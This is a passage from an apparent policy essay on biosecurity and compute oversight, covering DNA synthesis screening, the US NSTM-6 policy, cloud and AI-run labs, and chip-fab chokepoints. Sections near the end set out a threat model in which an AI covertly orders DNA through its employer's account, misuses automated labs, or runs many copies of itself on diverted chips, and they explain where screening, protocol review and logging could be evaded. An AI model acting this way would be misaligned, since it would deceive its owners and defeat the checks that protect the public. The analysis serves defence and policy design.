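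Software can screen sequences very cheaply, so most of the expense comes from checking customers. In a study cited by IFP, a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while a reviewer with AI assistance cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so at the low end the human check would add 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A company that screens pays this cost while its less careful competitors do not, and it gets little in return because preventing an attack benefits everyone.

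Suppliers have also lacked an agreed list of what to look for. The IAEA has a fixed quantity of plutonium to watch for, but no government had published a detailed standard for dangerous sequences when the IFP report came out, so companies used different databases. Suppliers risk shipping something dangerous if they flag too few orders, but lose honest customers if they flag too many. An industry-led group has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, though Epstein and colleagues noted in June 2026 that it had not yet issued a standard.

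### Two tests of screening

In the best-known test of the whole purchasing process, a team led by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered DNA from 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval. The orders contained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 suppliers shipped DNA, although the buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the team as saying that the results describe screening practices in October 2023.

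The IGSC called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members, so even if it is right about them, its reply does not excuse the whole industry. If the IGSC is right, suppliers screening the customer were reassured by the name of a respected institution, even though that institution's own staff had designed the order to be worrying.

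The result does not show that an ordinary buyer could have made the virus. In a trial partly funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. AI models from mid-2025 did not substantially improve their performance on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Today's models are much more capable. According to IFP, several unpublished studies support the view that suppliers' screening is inadequate. The researchers kept these studies private to avoid exposing weaknesses, which is sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge them.

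In a later test of the software alone, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft checked whether screening tools would recognise toxins that AI had redesigned. Working entirely on computers, they used protein-design tools to generate thousands of versions of a toxin. Most might have passed the screening systems then in use, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Over ten months, a larger group that included DNA suppliers developed a software update and distributed it to companies around the world. When they repeated the test, the updated software flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences, as Epstein and colleagues report. Wittmann and colleagues published the work in *Science* in October 2025.

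Some of the designs that passed would probably not have worked. A few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. But the 3% figure is for designs made with AI tools from about 2023. Better tools could make more designs that work, and the software would need testing against those designs too.

The repair was fast for this field because one update could improve screening at many companies, but it could not help at companies that did not screen. The IFP paper therefore argues that persuading or forcing more suppliers to screen is more urgent than perfecting the software.

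### Designs that are on no list

Sequence screening mainly flags DNA that resembles something already known to be dangerous. An AI might design a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the databases, and screening could miss it. Analysts who watched Iraq for centrifuges had a similar problem, because they were looking for the methods they considered likely.

*Beyond sequence similarity* argues for predicting what a sequence would do, whatever it looks like. There are too many possible proteins to list, but only a small share would work, since a protein has to obey physical and chemical constraints. The paper argues that software can learn those constraints. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and moving on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease.

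This seems the right direction, but unless the predictions of harm were very accurate, suppliers would have to question many more honest customers. A prediction that an unfamiliar protein might be harmful is harder for an expert to check than a match with a known pathogen, and biologists order unfamiliar proteins all the time.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually weaken it. If so, screening can allow time for vaccines and other defences but cannot replace them.

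Google DeepMind has developed a watermarking tool, SynthID Bio, which puts a recognisable mark into AI-generated protein sequences and structures without degrading the protein's function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, describes it as a proof of concept. If suppliers could read such marks, they could learn that a design came from an AI tool and examine it more closely, though the mark would not show what the protein does. Because natural proteins have no mark either, a missing mark would mean little unless most developers of design tools used watermarks.

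### The American policy of November 2026

The United States has been slow to make rules on screening, and those rules have been easy to reverse. The government's 2010 guidance was voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration drew up a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but the framework let suppliers vouch for their own screening. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

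NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through an approved screening tool, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government will phase in the rules, which take full effect in October 2027.

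The policy gives most of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards. NIST will write the screening standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences that the industry has lacked. It will also test screening tools and suppliers itself. Under the 2024 framework, a company could simply declare that it screened, and according to IFP, independent tests later found that some of these companies screened poorly.

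NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A laboratory that has one can make DNA without sending the design to an outside supplier, who would normally see it. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. The new policy goes further and requires the machines to refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Few laboratories have such machines today, but the machines are becoming able to make longer sequences. According to the IFP paper, it would be far easier to build in controls now than to add them to thousands of machines later, and nobody in the world works full-time on securing the machines.

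Suppliers have found it awkward to report their own customers, who expect confidentiality, so the policy now requires approved screening tools to send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers must separately report any concerns they cannot resolve.

The penalties fall on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. A violation can count against the researcher's whole institution, and the risk of losing grants gives universities a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

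A laboratory that takes no federal money is outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens is done in such laboratories. Suppliers that want federally funded customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but the policy doesn't require it. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

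Specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises reporting in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague and questioned the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried that it covers only new benchtop machines and only the United States, and that it does not address other ways of obtaining dangerous pathogens. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations.

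Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to private buyers. The Senate bill would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify customers, and would make the Department of Commerce responsible for the list of dangerous sequences. Both bills have bipartisan support, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president could revise.

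Large suppliers have endorsed legislation that would require screening across the American market, partly because it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June letter, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The signatories included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design.

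The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. In guidance published in October 2024, Britain asked suppliers to check both orders and customers, but compliance is voluntary. China has more suppliers of gene-length DNA than any other country and no national screening policy, though some of its largest companies have joined the IGSC.

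Epstein and colleagues report that some people consider screening requirements largely performative, because universities already supervise the research that uses this DNA. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon. The IFP authors reply that this record comes from a time when far fewer people had the necessary skills. They cite British research which estimated that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics. That estimate must depend on a guess about how often screening would stop a pandemic, so it is better evidence that screening is cheap than that it works.

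### Whether 80% coverage would be enough

The IFP authors want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. They argue that this could be enough if a would-be attacker can't tell which suppliers don't screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated the target the day after the White House issued its policy.

The simplest version of the argument takes one multiplication. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that their screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that buyers choose suppliers at random:

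0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Out of 100 dangerous orders, suppliers would flag 72. Another 8 would go to suppliers that screened but missed them, and 20 would go to suppliers that don't screen. Perfect screening at the same 80% of suppliers would raise the number flagged to 80, while the same imperfect screening at every supplier would raise it to 90. This supports the paper's argument that coverage should come before better software.

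The 72% figure assumes that buyers don't know which suppliers screen orders. If half of them knew and chose suppliers that don't, suppliers would flag only 36 of the 100 orders. If all of them did so, suppliers would flag none, however good the screening was elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that each supplier is equally likely to receive an order, although some companies are much larger than others. The 90% is also a simplification, because the IFP target is for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, not for suppliers to catch 90% of dangerous orders.

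The IFP paper does not rely on refusals alone. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that American car owners began fitting in the 1980s and 1990s so that police could trace stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one. According to the paper, car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

The comparison with car theft makes screening look better than it is in one way. Car thieves steal many cars, so a small risk of being caught each time adds up, as it does for an insider who steals repeatedly, but someone who needs only a few DNA orders takes the risk only a few times. With 80% coverage, though, the risk on a single order would already be much higher than a car thief's risk on a single theft, so the argument doesn't depend on the comparison being exact.

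The consequences of a refusal matter more. If refused buyers could keep trying at random without consequences, one of their orders would eventually get through. If reports to the police stopped half of the refused buyers from trying again, the share who eventually succeed would be 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 44%. If the reports stopped nine in ten, the share would fall to about 30%, close to the 28% who succeed at the first attempt. A refusal that leads to an FBI visit therefore prevents far more successful orders than one that nobody reports, which is a good reason for NSTM-6 to send flagged orders directly to the authorities.

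The paper's more detailed model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, includes deterrence, repeated attempts and arrests. In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefits grew quickly once coverage passed 50 or 60%. The paper calls 80% coverage "more of a target than a threshold". Nobody has observed enough real attackers to test the probabilities in such a model, so its overall pattern is more credible than its exact figures.

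Reaching 80% coverage would take several governments. The United States has about 25% of the world's gene-length suppliers, China 33% and the EU 11%. Even if every supplier in all three screened, coverage would be 69%, and the rest would have to come from other countries or from suppliers that screen voluntarily. American rules can reach some foreign companies through their customers. One German supplier that IFP spoke to started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a requirement covering the American market could affect roughly half of the world's orders. That would be a large gain, but it is at the lower end of the range where the model begins to show much benefit.

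Certifying suppliers is in some tension with keeping attackers uncertain about which ones screen. Honest researchers need to know which companies they may buy from, but the IFP paper warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would also help attackers. It favors national mandates, under which a buyer has to assume that any company in the country may be screening. NSTM-6 falls between the two, since it relies on certification and does not bind the whole market. Some uncertainty would remain, because a supplier without a certificate might still screen voluntarily. A law covering every supplier would remove most of the difficulty.

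### When the customer is an AI

Nearly all of this work assumes a human attacker who fears being caught. AI agents can already use websites and send emails. Mehta and Hopkins list acquiring materials among the steps of weapons development that AI now affects, citing a RAND evaluation that tested AI agents on acquiring DNA.

Sequence screening should work about as well against an AI as against a person, at least for known pathogens, because the software examines the DNA being ordered and not the buyer. Customer screening depends much more on who is really behind the purchase.

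An AI system that manages supplies for a real biotechnology company could order something its owners never asked for. The supplier would correctly confirm that the company exists, that the named scientist works there and that the laboratory does this kind of research. These checks show that the order came from a legitimate customer's account, but not that anyone at the company decided to place it. Finding out that software sent the order would not help much either, since a growing number of honest laboratories will buy their supplies that way.

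This is the insider problem again, except that the supplier can see only the owner. If the AI instead used the name of someone who had never dealt with the supplier, ordinary identity checks would be more likely to catch it, because they were designed to detect impostors.

Customer screening can still give the supplier someone to ask about a flagged order. The supplier could require the named scientist and the institution's biosafety officer to confirm the purchase themselves, through a channel that the laboratory's AI does not control. Both would have to understand the order well enough to notice if it was wrong, as with the two-person rule at nuclear plants. The added work would be tolerable if suppliers did this only for flagged orders, but Esvelt already expects NSTM-6 to give biosafety officers much more work.

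The IFP proposal is for a credential that a researcher would obtain once and use with every supplier. This would save money and could reveal suspicious patterns across companies. When AI agents place orders, though, the credential would have to show both that its holder is a respectable scientist and that they approved the particular purchase.

Deterrence would also work differently. An AI might not care about prosecution, and the person named on the order might be innocent. But under NSTM-6 the institution could lose federal funding over one violation, which gives it a reason to limit what its software can buy and to have someone read the invoices. An investigation that began with the wrong suspect could also lead to the system responsible, which the institution could then switch off.

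The larger gap is that screening is meant to catch pathogens and toxins, while an AI trying to build up a biological capability might spend months buying ordinary DNA for ordinary experiments. No supplier would have grounds to refuse those orders. If something else raised the alarm, investigators could still go back through eight years of purchases to see what the laboratory had bought, at least from suppliers that kept records.

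## Cloud labs and laboratories run by AI

Someone who has bought DNA still needs a laboratory to use it in. A cloud lab takes its instructions through software, so in principle an AI could use one without robots of its own or a human assistant. But people still do much of the work in these labs, and few of them accept outside customers.

### How a remote experiment runs

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes an experiment from start to finish. The customer opens an account by giving a name, a company or university, and payment details. The customer then uses the operator's software to set out the experiment, including the materials, the amounts and the order of the steps. The customer can post samples to the laboratory or use materials it keeps in stock.

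The software turns the plan into instructions for the machines, and robots carry them out. At the American company Strateos, which The Guardian visited in 2022, magnetic conveyor belts carried samples between instruments and robot arms loaded them. Customers can often see the data almost immediately and change the experiment while it runs. At the end they download a report, and sometimes the laboratory mails them the products.

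The operator can see who the customer claims to be, which materials arrive, every instruction and every measurement. A DNA supplier sees much less, because it cannot see what happens to its product after shipping it. But the operator's records do not show what the customer wants the results for. If a customer asks how well 200 versions of a protein withstand heat, the instructions are the same whether the protein is for a detergent or for something harmful. Brockmann and colleagues say that, apart from pathogens, toxins and chemicals already on control lists, operators have few warning signs to look for.

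They also think a cloud lab could help only with the development and testing stages of a weapons programme, and that it is highly unlikely anyone could use one to produce weapons on a military scale undetected. Customers still need laboratory experience to design a sensible experiment and work out why it failed, and robots cannot yet perform some techniques. A capable AI might supply some of the missing experience, but it would still be limited to techniques the robots can perform.

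### How many there are

A 2024 RAND survey found 15 organisations with cloud labs, few enough for inspectors to visit them all and far fewer than the 200 or so companies that make gene-length DNA. In 2026 a biosecurity researcher argued that the figure of 15 was misleading, because most of these labs serve only the organisation that owns them. By that account, only a handful sell time to outsiders, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks, and Strateos has been moving towards installing its software at clients' own sites.

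Both counts are useful. The smaller count, the handful of commercial laboratories, matters most for a stranger trying to buy laboratory time. An AI that already works for a drug company might never need to buy any, because it could have access to the company's own automated laboratory. Private laboratories, which only the larger count includes, are therefore at least as important as commercial ones when the AI is an insider.

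The commercial laboratories are also hard to use. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Emerald and Ginkgo each have their own software for describing experiments, and their staff work with new customers to adapt experiments to the machines. To do this, the staff ask what the customer is trying to achieve, so the process also serves as a fairly thorough customer check. This check may not last, since a company that wants more customers has a strong incentive to make signing up quicker.

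Cloud labs also have substitutes. Contract research companies, where people do the experiments, can handle much of the same work and are often better suited to unusual or one-off jobs. Watching every cloud lab would still miss experiments done at those companies.

### Export controls

NSTM-6, the American policy on DNA screening, covers how laboratories obtain DNA but not the experiments they run. Brockmann and colleagues examine whether export controls could fill that gap. They start with the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.

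Export rules are clearest for physical goods. A customer may need a licence to send a listed toxin to a laboratory abroad, and the laboratory may need one to send a listed product back. The rules are harder to apply to data and software. Experimental results can count as controlled technology, but most of what a cloud lab produces is early research, which an exemption for basic science may cover. Operators usually let customers use their software over the internet without giving them a copy, and governments disagree about whether this is an export.

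Governments can require a licence even for unlisted items, but only if someone first suspects a link to weapons. Prosecutors in many countries must also prove that the exporter intended to break the rules, which is difficult when a customer has only typed instructions into a website.

Brockmann and colleagues recommend that officials explain the rules to cloud labs, many of which are start-ups with little experience of export law. This would cost little and make it harder for a lab to claim ignorance later. It would do little to stop an AI from misusing its employer's account at a laboratory in the same country, because nothing would cross a border.

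### What people did in two AI-run experiments

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston to cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The method, called cell-free protein synthesis, uses the extracted contents of cells instead of living cells. Its many ingredients affect one another, so finding a good recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them in plates with 384 small wells, and an instrument measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round. It designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for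 the previous record, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University had set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that controlled the machines. They also prepared the ingredients, loaded them and cleared up afterwards. When identical mixtures gave very different results in the first round, people changed the stock solutions and tested the new ones by hand. They also bought additional ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, when a supplier sold them.

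Before the fourth round, the team improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, but so much had changed at once that the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the model.

The 40% figure also depends partly on human choices. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous recipe. The new recipes used less of both, in amounts that the standard procedure fixed for every mixture. By the paper's figures, these reductions account for roughly five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre. GPT-5's main achievement was finding mixtures that produced more protein despite the reductions, with help from the improved extract. The record result came from tests in small tubes, which the paper describes as manual.

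OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight to improve protocols and handle ingredients. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and current models would probably need less help with planning, but they would still need somebody to prepare the cell extract.

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives its software more freedom. A user describes the aim of an experiment in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents plans the rest. The team published its work in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes six agents. Four of them search the literature, propose improvements to the experiment, check which chemicals are available and choose a procedure. The fifth writes the code for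 the instruments, and the sixth runs it and reports the results.

To make this possible, the researchers reduced each instrument to a few simple commands described in plain language. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. In one test, the agent that wrote the code left out a step, which would have run the instruments on empty wells, but it found and corrected the error.

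The *Nature* paper reports four applications using more than 20 types of instrument. In the longest, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital information in DNA and read it back without error, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. AutoDNA also identified a cancer mutation that clinical tests had found, and completed experiments 3.2 times faster by running them in parallel. Its DNA synthesis yields were comparable to experts'. In the earlier version, five rounds of changes raised the yield of each step from 93% to about 98%, on a test sequence only eight letters long.

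EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that people only maintained the equipment, for instance by restocking chemicals. But Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), drawing on the paper, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared chemicals, replenished supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Turner adds that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

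The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials and runs overnight without staff, also needs human help. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that when a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. The lab's 2023 paper announcing dozens of new materials later needed a correction, after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

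To use any of these laboratories secretly, an AI would therefore depend on people who are often in the room. Those people would see the materials and machines, though they might not understand what an experiment was for.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Laboratory instruments from different makers usually can't communicate with each other, and specialists can take weeks or months to connect them. In August 2026 Anthropic released an early version of a common system, the Model Hardware Standard, to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, calls it the company's first venture into physical AI.

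The Model Hardware Standard adds a piece of software called a driver to each device. The driver accepts simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature or "write" to set one. It also produces a file that lists, for an AI agent, the device's functions, its adjustable settings and the safety limits the driver will enforce. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, this cuts the time needed to connect equipment to hours or minutes. The standard works with any device that software can already control, and with AI models from any company.

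Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to connect instruments on three incompatible computers and ran one kind of drug-testing experiment about three times faster than before. The agents still have trouble with physical problems. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foam in the samples as software bugs until researchers corrected it.

A single command format would make laboratories easier to monitor. At present, an investigator might have to piece together records from several manufacturers' programs. One microscope setup needed programs from seven manufacturers before its owner adopted the standard. If every command passed through similar drivers, a laboratory could keep one readable record of what its AI had told each machine to do. This record would be useful even when an agent wrote a script and let the machines run by themselves, as long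 as it included the commands and not only the agent's reasoning. Someone would have to keep the record where the agent could not change it.

The disadvantage is that the standard could make automation cheap almost everywhere. Anthropic now decides which laboratories get access but plans to make the standard open source, after which anyone could use it without permission. Makers of laboratory robots are adding support for it, and so is Raspberry Pi, which sells small, inexpensive computers to hobbyists. Anthropic says it will publish safety guidance with the open version and is still developing its protections against misuse.

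Overall, the standard will probably help a laboratory monitor its own AI but make it harder for a government to know which laboratories have one. The benefit depends on each laboratory choosing to keep good records, while automation can spread just because the product is convenient.

### Checks on the experiment itself

The safety limits in a driver protect people and equipment. They might stop an agent from overheating a sample or swinging a robot arm into a wall. Ginkgo's software checked that the machines could physically carry out GPT-5's designs, and AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it. A harmful but technically sound experiment could pass all of these checks.

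James Zou, whose commentary accompanied the AutoDNA paper, distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity and wants laboratories to screen experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that such a laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress. Turner also calls for access controls and records of who approved the work.

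Checking customers is the most familiar of these measures and the least useful against an AI. Brockmann and colleagues question how well a cloud lab could verify the address and affiliation a customer gives. An AI working for a genuine customer would pass the check anyway, as it would when ordering DNA.

Reviewing the protocol is more promising because the reviewer examines the work itself, whoever requested it. The reviewer has to consider the whole experiment, since a single step, such as warming a tube, reveals almost nothing. Some cloud labs already screen the experiments they receive, but the tools are immature. Mathew's *OmnyraCloud* presents a system that uses a language model to assess a complete protocol in five stages. Gault's *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (2026) describes one that represents a protocol as linked steps and looks for features that should trigger a review.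 Both systems are prototypes from hackathons, short events where people build software. Nobody yet knows how many dangerous experiments such tools would miss in a working laboratory, or how many harmless ones they would delay.

Stronger evidence comes from a restriction that Ginkgo imposed for practical reasons. GPT-5 could choose only from a list of approved ingredients and amounts, within procedures that people had written. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had serious errors in their design. In one, GPT-5 changed an amount that should have been fixed, and the wells received too much liquid. The software did not check for this, so the team added a rule. In the other, a calculation error left only two sugars in each well.

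These mistakes were unintentional and the experiment was harmless, so they do not show how well the restriction would work against a system trying to get around it. But a biologist can review a list of permitted ingredients and procedures once, before the work starts, whereas reviewing all 29,527 mixtures would have meant reading more than 160 a day for six months. A laboratory could let its AI work freely within an approved list and require a person's permission for anything new. Such a rule would make AutoDNA somewhat less useful, because choosing the ingredients and steps is part of what it does.

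Human approval works only if the person understands the request and has time to think about it. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist who commented on AutoDNA, worried that people who set up such a system "can't keep track of it" afterwards. At Ginkgo's pace of fewer than three plates a day, a person could have approved each one. But they might not still have been reading carefully after the four-hundredth plate, given how the guards at Y-12 responded to repeated alarms.

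Records are the best-developed measure, because automated laboratories produce them anyway. Brockmann and colleagues note that these laboratories record every action and all the data, which could help investigators afterwards. But a record that a robot moved tube 14 doesn't prove what was in the tube. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns of contamination, mixed-up samples and unnoticed failures, and calls for records good enough to audit.

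Turner wants evaluators to test the entire system by giving AI agents access to a laboratory's tools and checking whether its screening stops prohibited experiments before they run. This would provide the evidence now missing on whether protocol review and human approval work. A laboratory could run the test safely by disconnecting the machines and recording which experiments the screening would have allowed.

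### Automation in ordinary laboratories

There could be only a few commercial cloud labs for some time, because they are expensive to build and customers with unusual experiments may do better elsewhere. But their small number will matter less as other laboratories automate their own equipment.

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that already writes biological procedures and runs them on automated equipment. In July, a subsidiary of the Chinese instrument maker MGI Tech announced a similar product (MGI Tech, 2026). A basic robot for moving liquids costs about $16,000, and free software can control it. Smith and colleagues expect automated experiments to replace a growing share of traditional laboratory work within a few years.

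In NPR's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, looks forward to a time when "everyday people can ask scientific questions". Drew Endy, who welcomed NSTM-6 with reservations, says in the same report that the difficulty of controlling biology has protected it so far. He thinks governments can manage the risks but need to act well before a disaster.

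Automation may spread more slowly than its promoters hope. A cheap robot can move liquid but cannot do everything a biology laboratory does, and someone still has to maintain it and prepare the materials. For the next few years, most automated laboratories will probably have staff who know the equipment well and may notice an experiment that nobody remembers requesting.

Governments could ask instrument makers to build in controls, as NSTM-6 does for machines that make DNA. This would be harder for general equipment. A DNA synthesizer must receive the sequence it is making, so it can reject a dangerous one, but a liquid-handling robot receives only positions and volumes. For the robot, the check would have to be in the software that plans the whole experiment, which a laboratory can replace more easily than the machine.

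Timothy Lee argues that a new technology needs real experiments. Testing laboratories would therefore be a good place to watch if a few companies did the testing and reviewed every protocol. But as ordinary laboratories automate, more of it could happen in universities and drug companies that have no outside customers to check. Their own staff and biosafety officers would then be the main people able to notice an AI running experiments it shouldn't. They would need to know what their AI was allowed to do and be able to stop the machines.

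## Advanced chips: a fab's hidden customer and missing shipments

An AI that plans experiments or controls robots runs in a data centre, and the number of chips there limits how many copies of itself it can run at once. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. If one copy of a human-level worker needed 10¹⁴, as Holden Karnofsky assumed, one H100 could in theory run 20 copies, and 10,000 H100s could run 200,000. Karnofsky's assumption was rough, and memory limits would probably lower the real number, but the estimate suggests that even a few thousand missing chips could matter.

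Machines need chips too. A robot needs a chip in its body or a link to a data centre to interpret camera images and decide how to move. But the simple chips that control motors and pumps are cheap and made in enormous numbers. The industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year, and a small percentage of them are advanced AI processors (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Watching advanced chips might therefore reveal an AI preparing to run many copies of itself or direct many robots, but it would not reveal one buying ordinary machine parts.

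### Why leading fabs are easy to watch

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen chip factories, called fabs, could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, a category that includes the leading AI processors. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate this work. The most advanced fabs depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and export controls already cover those machines.

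A leading fab is expensive, large and fragile. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that these traits would make a worldwide pause in AI chip production feasible, because rival governments could each check that the fabs had stopped. Satellite images and electricity use would show whether a fab was running. They also see no technological obstacle to spotting a new fab being built. A secret fab would be much harder to build than an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

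Leading fabs are among the best chokepoints because few companies run them, they have few substitutes, and their activity leaves visible traces. But TSMC, which runs the most important of them, made chips for a customer it was not allowed to supply.

### The Huawei dies

The Chinese company Huawei is on an American trade list that bars it from receiving goods made with US technology. TSMC's equipment contains US technology, so the ban covers what its Taiwan fabs make. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) that ended up with Huawei.

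TSMC thought it was working for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, not Huawei. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* quotes two unnamed people who said the US Department of Commerce investigated this work because a chip that Sophgo had ordered matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The match links Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor, but it does not prove who at either company arranged the transfer.

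The discovery came from outside the fab, when TechInsights, a company that takes electronic products apart to see who made the components, examined a Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* credits both TechInsights and TSMC with the discovery, and reports that TSMC then stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation.

By then Huawei probably had millions of dies. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips of the matching design, which had likely gone to Huawei.

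CSIS calculated that 2 million dies would be enough for a million Ascend 910C processors, at two dies each. It also reported that only about 75% of these processors survive assembly, which would leave 750,000. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has put the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance. On those figures, the dies could supply as much computing power as about 450,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware argues instead that the dies were for the original Ascend 910 and that the 910C contains only one computing die, made in China. If so, the H100 estimate is unreliable, though the number of dies TSMC shipped would be the same.

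Huawei also needed a special kind of fast memory to finish the processors. CSIS thinks Huawei probably had time to stockpile this memory legally, because an American plan to restrict sales to China leaked in August 2024 but did not take effect until December. Controlling this second component could have limited the damage from losing track of the first, but four months' notice weakened that protection.

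TSMC knew exactly what chips it had made but was wrong about who they were for. Even a perfect count of its output would have shown none missing, so an inspector who checked only the fab's production would have made the same mistake.

TSMC might have caught this earlier by comparing new orders with designs it had made for banned customers, much as DNA suppliers compare orders with known pathogens. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC made dies for Huawei's original Ascend 910 until September 2020, so the comparison could have found a match if the later dies were for the same processor. This check would work only for designs that a fab had made before.

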